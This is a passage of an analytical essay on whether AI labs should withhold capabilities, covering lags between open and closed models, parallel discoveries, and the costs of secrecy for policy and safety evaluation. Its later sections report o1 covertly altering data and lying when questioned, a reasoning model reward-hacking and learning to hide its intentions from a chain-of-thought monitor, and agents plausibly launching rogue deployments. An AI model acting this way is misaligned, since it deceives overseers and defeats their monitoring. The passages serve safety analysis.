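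Raschka's 93 days run from 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, to the date of his calculation. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Fable 5.1, on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out and 29 days before the calculation. A lag measured his way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Moonshot had also been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1's release (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For the rival-arrival date, 52 days is the best of the three figures, though Moonshot presumably had the model working somewhat earlier.

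The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Lee and Barry put it at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scores 160 on a version of Epoch AI's index built from security tests, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview is slightly higher at 165. The six to seven months therefore count back from mid-October, not from August, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights and the model was between four and six months behind. By October the best closed models had reached 171.

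In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed on its own security tests like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The measured lag depends on the choice of test as well as the field. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged much further behind on eight tests with private questions than on nine with public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more.

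| Estimate | Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Many tests combined | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Many tests combined | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Many tests combined | 93 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Security tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Security tests | 6 to 7 months |
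| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

I would not read a trend into these rows, since no two groups measured the same thing.

Two estimates hint at how fast a gap can close once a follower applies a new method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek-V3 9.8 months behind the closed models in December 2024. Raschka puts R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model and released the following month, only 130 days behind. The estimates use different indexes, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. But reasoning training seems to have removed about half of DeepSeek's lag within a month, and OpenAI had demonstrated in September 2024 that such training worked. The 130-day gap is therefore partly a result of that demonstration, and nobody can say how long it would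 have been if OpenAI had hidden o1 altogether.

### The gap between the closed labs

Epoch AI's scores also allow a rough count for the labs at the very front:

| Model to match | Released | A rival that matched it | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), 150.0 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 153.5 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 153.5 | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 153.7 | 23 |
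| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 155.3 | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI), 155.9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI), 155.9 | 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), 156.6 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 166 | 1 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 166 | 29 for chosen partners, 42 for the public |

Each row names one rival, and another may have matched the leading model sooner. The scores are also imprecise, and Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.2 is about 151 to 161, so a difference of a fraction of a point means nothing. Still, the time to match a leading model ranges from zero to a little over three months, and is under six weeks in most rows. On these figures, a closed lab that had kept its newest model entirely secret would usually have delayed the first demonstration of that capability level by weeks, plus any extra time its rivals would have needed without seeing it.

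Released models are also a poor guide to what a rival is about to release. In early September 2026, Google's newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, a level that OpenAI had passed in March. Anyone judging by released models would have put Google about six months behind. Gemini 4 Argon then scored 166 in October. Google must already have been developing it in September, so it was far closer than it looked. A lab that withheld a model that month because it seemed to have a six-month lead over Google would have badly misjudged its position.

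These gaps are short partly because labs release slightly better models every couple of months, so rivals have only a little to match each time. Rivals might take much longer to match a large advance, which is also what a lab would have most reason to hide. Older cases are more informative about advances of that size.

### How long GPT-3 and GPT-4 stood alone

Ben Cottier's 2022 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities traced how models like GPT-3 spread between labs. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, describing the method in considerable detail. DeepMind had a comparable model, Gopher, about seven months later but did not disclose it publicly until December 2021. Meta released OPT-175B, whose weights researchers could obtain on request, in May 2022, nearly two years after GPT-3.

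Gopher shows why the three dates should be kept separate. DeepMind announced it 18 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but was actually only seven months behind. Gopher also shows that the limit on how long a leader's silence can hide a capability depends on the runner-up disclosing its own model. If OpenAI had hidden GPT-3 and DeepMind had acted as it did, the public would not have learned of such a model until a third company announced one or DeepMind announced Gopher at the end of 2021.

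The dates don't separate the effect of GPT-3's fame from other causes. Meta set out to match GPT-3's size and performance, so GPT-3 at least gave it a target. DeepMind's case is harder to judge. Seven months is a short time to prepare the data and computers for a model that size and then train it, which suggests that DeepMind was already well prepared. I doubt that publicity saved it many months, but DeepMind could have prepared for a large training run before deciding to fund it, and GPT-3 was a strong reason to do so.

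OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-4, keeping the method secret but letting the public use the model from March 2023. Google published comparable scores for Gemini Ultra that December, and Anthropic's Claude 3 followed in March 2024. Rivals therefore took between nine months and a year to match GPT-4 after its release, and up to 19 months after it finished training.

Open-weight developers took longer still. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls Meta's Llama-2-70B, released in July 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier, but it scored 113 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-4's 126. Llama 3.1 405B had overtaken GPT-4 by July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4's release. Raschka lists Llama 3.1 as only 71 days behind because he counts from the release of the first closed model to reach its level. Closed models had improved so little since GPT-4 that none had reached that level earlier.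 By the same method, a slightly weaker model that only matched GPT-4 would have been 16 months behind.

GPT-4's long lead was due at least partly to the computing power needed to train it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 26 times as much computation to train as Llama-2-70B, and a company without that much hardware could not have copied GPT-4 even with full knowledge of the method. Better methods later reduced the computation needed. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4 after training with roughly a sixth of the computation. Secrecy also held rivals back, but the dates alone don't show how much of the delay was due to secrecy and how much to computing power.

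OpenAI's forecasters considered delaying GPT-4 by a further six months. Rivals who could see and use GPT-4 took at least nine months to match it, and they would hardly have been faster without it. So OpenAI could almost certainly have waited the extra six months and still been first, which would have delayed the first demonstration of a model of that quality by the full six months. Hardly any lab has had that option since. By 2026, two or three competitors would have overtaken a lab that waited six months.

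### When two labs find the same thing

Mathematics offers clearer cases than general test scores, because a theorem is either proved or it isn't. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition mentions three variables and holds if at least one of them has the value the condition specifies. The puzzle is to determine whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, which is about a million billion for 50 variables. Faster methods existed, but as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that the worst cases always need exponential time, meaning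 that the work grows at least as fast as c^n for some fixed number c above 1.

Anthropic published its own refutation within about a day. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so no such c exists. The method also counts all the solutions, which is harder than finding whether one exists. According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, after writing 14 million tokens. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

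So Anthropic had the central idea ten days before OpenAI announced anything. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the public would probably have learned from Anthropic, a few days or weeks later, that the hypothesis was false. Anthropic also gained nothing from its ten days of silence, which look like ordinary time spent writing a paper, and it ended up announcing second.

The gap between rivals was even shorter at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score. Google DeepMind announced the same result for its own model two days later. Both models solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. If OpenAI had withheld its result, the first public demonstration would have come two days later.

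The refutation proves that Anthropic didn't need the announcement for the core algorithm, because its model finished on 16 October and the announcement came on the 26th. Such pairs don't prove the broader claim that labs don't need each other's demonstrations.

But those dates can't rule out other kinds of influence. "No human input" describes how the model worked on the problem and doesn't explain why somebody gave it that problem. OpenAI had asked outside experts to help with its release, so people beyond the company knew of the result before the public did. There is no evidence that any of them talked, and Anthropic calls the two results independent. Rumours do influence what labs work on, though, as with OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem.

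The olympiad pair is even weaker evidence, because all the labs had to compete in the same week. Two labs whose systems had become good enough months apart would have appeared to reach that level at the same time. DeepMind had also announced a silver-medal score the year before, so any competitor could see that gold was probably within reach and plan for the following July.

If two labs each solved a problem on an independent, random day of the same year, they would finish within ten days of each other only about 5% of the time. Labs now attempt many problems, and people remember the ties, so we should expect a few coincidences. (OpenAI announced two other results along with the refutation, and Anthropic's paper matches only the refutation.) Even so, a very close finish more likely means that something common to both labs set the timing. The innocent explanation is that their models became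 strong enough at about the same time because they were built with similar methods and similar amounts of computing power. The methods were similar partly because each lab had spent years watching what the other released, so two labs can work independently over a given fortnight and still have relied heavily on each other's work over the preceding two years.

The fortnight is the relevant period for a lab deciding whether to announce a particular result. If a competitor is about to find the same thing, keeping quiet gains only days, and the lab can seldom know whether a competitor is that close. Silence might achieve more over the longer period, but only if the lab kept quiet about the whole line of work that led to the result and the other leading labs did the same. Even then, followers would limit the gain by catching up. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 within 52 days of its release, though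 it had Anthropic's public models to learn from and, if Anthropic's accusations are right, to copy. It would have needed longer without them, and no measured gap includes that extra time.

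## What withholding costs the public and safety work

A lab that hides a result from its rivals also hides it from legislators, outside researchers and everyone else who might want to prepare for it. Critics of withholding think these people often lose more than the rivals do.

### Progress that arrives in a jump

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that publishing what AI systems can and can't do makes the world safer, even if it attracts more investment. He had in mind test results, the tests themselves, frank accounts of a model's weaknesses, and some details of how to build agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps). He was not defending the release of weights or training recipes. His argument goes roughly like this:

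1. Knowing more about capabilities reduces risk. A lab that underestimates its own model spends too little on security, and governments respond mostly to capabilities they know about. Christiano thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".
2. Publishing speeds the field up less than people fear. Those pushing hardest already know the models well and are running short of chips and trained staff, so published results mostly inform everyone else.
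3. Some of the speed-up comes back later. When few people work on agents, easy improvements pile up like "dry tinder" and go quickly once money arrives. Using them up now leaves fewer for later. Christiano guessed that one day of acceleration now gives back half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9.
4. A later day is worth more than a day now, probably at least twice as much, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying attention.

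Steps 3 and 4 combine into a simple sum. If a day of acceleration gives back a fraction g of a day, and a later day is worth v present days, the net gain in present days is:

g·v − 1

Christiano guessed that half of each day lost to acceleration comes back later and that a later day is worth two present ones, so acceleration breaks even. If a later day is worth four present ones, the world has a net gain of one present day for each day lost. If no time comes back, it loses the full day, however much later days are worth. After adding the benefits of step 1, he made a "wild guess" that sharing information does five to ten times as much good as harm.

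Unlike an overhang of finished models that nobody outside has seen, the dry tinder builds up only if other developers are holding back, so the argument depends on what rivals would have done anyway. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* made much the same point, calling this the main question to settle first. If rivals are already working at full effort, silence doesn't slow them and only keeps the public uninformed. Publishing does speed them up if they have cut their effort, as in the Bayesian example where silence gained 30 months, and then the sum above matters a great deal.

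Step 2 looks weaker now than it did in 2023. OpenAI's success with o1 apparently changed even Dario Amodei's plans, though he knew language models as well as anyone. Step 3 has probably weakened too. Christiano chose agents because he thought developers were neglecting them, and labs have since made them a main product. By his reckoning, the average fraction given back across all kinds of progress is zero, since speeding everything up by a day brings powerful AI exactly a day closer.

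When labs match each other's capabilities within weeks, a lab that withholds a demonstration delays its rivals very little, and the public waits only a few weeks for another lab's announcement. Christiano's argument matters more when one lab has a long lead or when all the leading labs keep quiet, though a long lead is also when silence might delay rivals most.

Another reader suggested a compromise: publish only the best score any model achieved on each task. The public would learn how far AI had come, and labs should have less reason to compete for first place, but rivals would still learn what is possible. The evaluation team Christiano was writing about, which later became METR, had already done something similar by publishing how many agents completed each task.

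### Releasing in small steps

In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued against long silences on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI describes as AI generally smarter than humans). It said society should meet AGI gradually, because releasing a series of steadily stronger systems gives people time to try them, find out what goes wrong and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI conceded that the balance of benefits and harms could change, and listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible reasons.

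OpenAI's later essay *How we think about safety and alignment* connects the argument to a change in how the company views AGI. OpenAI used to imagine AGI as a single moment, which made it sensible to treat weak systems with great caution, as it did when it held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a continuous series of systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that OpenAI was already practising gradual release when it released GPT-2 in stages.

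The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten) that a company that really wanted society to adapt would release one system and wait until people had adjusted before releasing another. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander also doubted that time lost now would be regained later. The safety researchers he had spoken to were already fully occupied with existing models, and the labs that had tried to build a lead had soon lost it.

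His point about waiting means that a preference for gradual release can be a reason to withhold. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. If OpenAI had waited the further six months its forecasters considered, the public would have had nine and a half months between the two. If a lab showed every model three months late, the public would be three months behind, but the steps between models would be no bigger. The case for gradual release is an argument against uneven delays, such as when a lab hides a year of progress and then releases it all at once.

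### Whether governments would have woken up later

Perrigo wrote that ChatGPT "woke regulators up" to a danger Amodei had worried about for years, that advanced AI could be catastrophically risky if handled badly. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's launch, Amodei told US senators that systems able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025. He had held Claude back in the summer of 2022 partly to avoid a race. ChatGPT started that race, but it also got lawmakers to listen to his warnings.

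If governments start preparing only when they see a capability, silence delays them by its full length, D months. By the formula used earlier for Claude, it delays later AI systems by only D·(1 − 1/r) months, where r is how much the rush multiplies the field's speed. The time governments have before any given system arrives therefore shrinks by:

D − D·(1 − 1/r) = D/r

Holding Claude back probably delayed rivals' rush by three months. If that rush doubled the pace of AI development, governments lost a month and a half of preparation, while safety researchers, who already knew about the problem before ChatGPT, gained a month and a half. The trade-off is worse if the rush was smaller. If the pace rose by only a quarter, governments lost about 2.4 months and researchers gained about 18 days. Complete secrecy might have extended the delay to six and a half months at most, but governments would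 then have lost more than three months of preparation even if the rush doubled the pace.

So withholding demonstrations for longer would very likely have delayed policy more than it delayed AI. How much this matters depends on what governments did with the extra time. Noticing AI in November instead of February makes little difference if the first serious law takes years to pass anyway.

How much a demonstration alarms people outside the field also depends on how the lab presents it. Tens of millions of people used ChatGPT, and politicians could try it themselves. Researchers took o1 far more seriously than ordinary users did, so its release gave rivals useful information but did little to alarm anyone else. Claude Mythos Preview alarmed Washington even though almost nobody could use it. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says the administration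 had favoured leaving AI companies alone until Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. On 2 June, the administration issued an executive order setting up federal screening of some frontier models for up to 30 days before release. A lab can evidently warn a government without a public release if the danger is concrete enough, and thousands of flaws in familiar software are easier to grasp than a score on a mathematics exam.

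### A few dozen people checking a secret system

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, used to worry that openness would make the race worse, but he changed his mind. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he guessed that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears about it. He expects the gap to grow when a lab reaches AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, because the lab's leaders will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down, and will be using the system to build better ones.

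Kokotajlo argues that in that situation, only a few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Some failures would be easy to notice and fix. But a system more capable than its developers might try to stop them from noticing, and one such failure could be catastrophic. If the system turned out to be safe, the same small group would control something powerful enough to tempt them to abuse it.

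He used to accept these risks because he thought announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will be racing "pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The o1 episode counts against part of Kokotajlo's argument. A rival that is already spending all it has may be spending it on the wrong approach, and a demonstration would then help it. Espionage doesn't fully answer this objection, since an American start-up can't spy on its competitors as well as the Soviet Union could. But the argument still holds if the extra speed is small compared with the value of more people checking. That is plausible for a system that could be catastrophic by itself, but much less so for a chatbot.

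Kokotajlo proposes that labs post their best internal test scores, publish the case for thinking their systems safe, and let employees criticise it openly. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the safety questions. Labs would not have to publish the models' weights.

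Giving researchers access is the riskiest part. Developers have trained useful reasoning models on about 17,000 examples, which is fewer than two from each researcher. Monitoring should catch one person collecting that many, but Anthropic has had trouble with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, so someone would probably try to split the collection across many accounts. Publishing scores and a safety case would reveal much less than access would.

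### Testing a model without reading its reasoning

Hiding a model's chain of thought can also hinder safety testers. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes two outside evaluations weakened by missing information.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In one data-processing task, o1 secretly altered the data to suit its own goal 19% of the time. When Apollo questioned it, o1 denied its misbehaviour or invented an explanation in 99% of cases. Apollo couldn't read o1's reasoning and had to ask it for short summaries, which are a poor substitute when the model lies so readily about its actions.

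METR tested how well o1 could carry out long tasks by itself. It found that the model did about as well as people given two hours per attempt, but estimated that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for instance because o1 used the tools incorrectly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had used in training. METR therefore couldn't treat its result as a good upper limit on what o1 could do. Christiano worried about underestimates of this kind because they may lead a lab or government to take too few precautions.

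OpenAI makes a serious counterargument that hidden reasoning is more honest. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model on coding tasks. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions, because the model often stated its plan in plain words such as "Let's hack". OpenAI then penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning set off the monitor. The model cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the model had learned to keep its intentions out of its chain of thought.

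The result supports OpenAI's first reason for hiding o1's reasoning, since a lab that shows customers the raw text will be tempted to train the model to make it presentable. DeepSeek did train R1 to write more readable reasoning. OpenAI recommends leaving the reasoning unrestricted and, if users need to see something, having a separate model summarise it. The temptation to train for presentable text is a good reason to hide raw reasoning from the public, but it doesn't apply to Apollo or METR, which don't need the text to be presentable.

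In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) accept that competitors could train on a model's raw reasoning and that it sometimes contains dangerous information, so they would give it only to qualified outsiders such as accredited researchers, governments and evaluators working inside the labs. Without that access, outsiders can't check a lab's claims about how readable or truthful its model's reasoning is. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some relevant measurements, but none publishes the full set they recommend, and the labs' methods differ too much for easy comparison.

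A dispute in September 2026 shows how secrecy can backfire. OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than earlier ones. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Press reports suggested that OpenAI had adopted a design that lets the model reason more without writing it down, but OpenAI didn't categorically confirm this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting.

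If the reports were wrong, publishing a few details of the design could have corrected them. Instead, rivals heard a rumour that a less readable design had given OpenAI an advantage. Pachocki and Greenblatt had both co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which asked developers to measure how well others can monitor their models and to publish the results. OpenAI did publish results for Astra, and without them outsiders would have had nothing to argue about.

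### Power for those with access

While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners it chose, it controlled who could use the best tool for finding software flaws. The Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy think tank, objects that restrictions like this concentrate power over AI in a few companies and government agencies, and that less scrupulous companies will cite the precedent. It also thinks the restrictions distract from the real weakness, badly defended software. The US government proposed cutting $700 million from its own cybersecurity agency while it was working on screening AI models.

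Events in June gave the objection some support. On 12 June, after Amazon told White House officials about a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic withdrew both products because it couldn't easily comply. The Stimson Center concludes that countries relying on American models could lose them overnight and may turn to Chinese ones. It also suspects that the government could use safety reviews to punish companies it dislikes, because the government had recently clashed with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

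Anthropic's partners used their privileged access to Mythos to find flaws in important software, and fixing those flaws also protects people who never had access. The Stimson Center itself concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right in this case. The partners' advantage was also brief, because anyone could download GLM-5.3 by late August. Four months of exclusive access gave a handful of firms a head start, but if the leading labs ever had a lead of several years, the same policy would give them something closer to control.

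### Telling evaluators and governments but not rivals

Many of these costs fall on people who don't intend to build a competing model, so a lab could show them what it hides from rivals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI tried this in February and March 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), they gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states this finding about AI companies in general, which warns the public without revealing to rivals who is ahead.

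An evaluator can also publicly disagree with a company after seeing its confidential information. After seeing unpublished material from Anthropic, METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Readers couldn't see all the evidence, but they learned that an independent evaluator had reviewed it and wasn't convinced.

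Such arrangements mostly depend on the labs' goodwill. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that access is inconsistent and that evaluators often have days instead of weeks to test a model. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share details of a model's architecture when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of accidental leaks.

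The law fills only some of the gaps. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the European AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. According to TNW, the report covers the developer's tests, its safeguards and any outside evaluations, with five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. But a lab can use a model internally for months before this deadline, and that is the period Kokotajlo worries about. The EU's AI Act requires earlier notice that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, but that reveals little about what the model can do.

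California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, deals with internal use more directly. It requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. A developer must publish a report only when it deploys a new model, so a lab can comply without telling the public anything about a model it is withholding.

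Kokotajlo expects confidential disclosure to governments to fail in the case he fears most. He argues that a lab's leaders would want to bring in the president early, because a president who already shares the secret will treat a whistleblower as a traitor. Disclosure would be harder for a lab to control if it went to several bodies that don't answer to one another, such as a regulator, a legislative committee and an outside evaluator.

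But each additional person who knows about a hidden model might reveal it. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so each month. Then 20 people would have about an 89% chance of keeping the secret for six months and 100 people about a 55% chance, while 10,000 would almost certainly fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes two ways to lower the risk: clean rooms, which are isolated environments where auditors can study secret material, and clean teams, whose members see the secrets but take no part in competitive decisions. Neither stops someone from casually mentioning that a model exists, and in 2022 a rumour of that kind was apparently enough to make OpenAI launch ChatGPT in two weeks.
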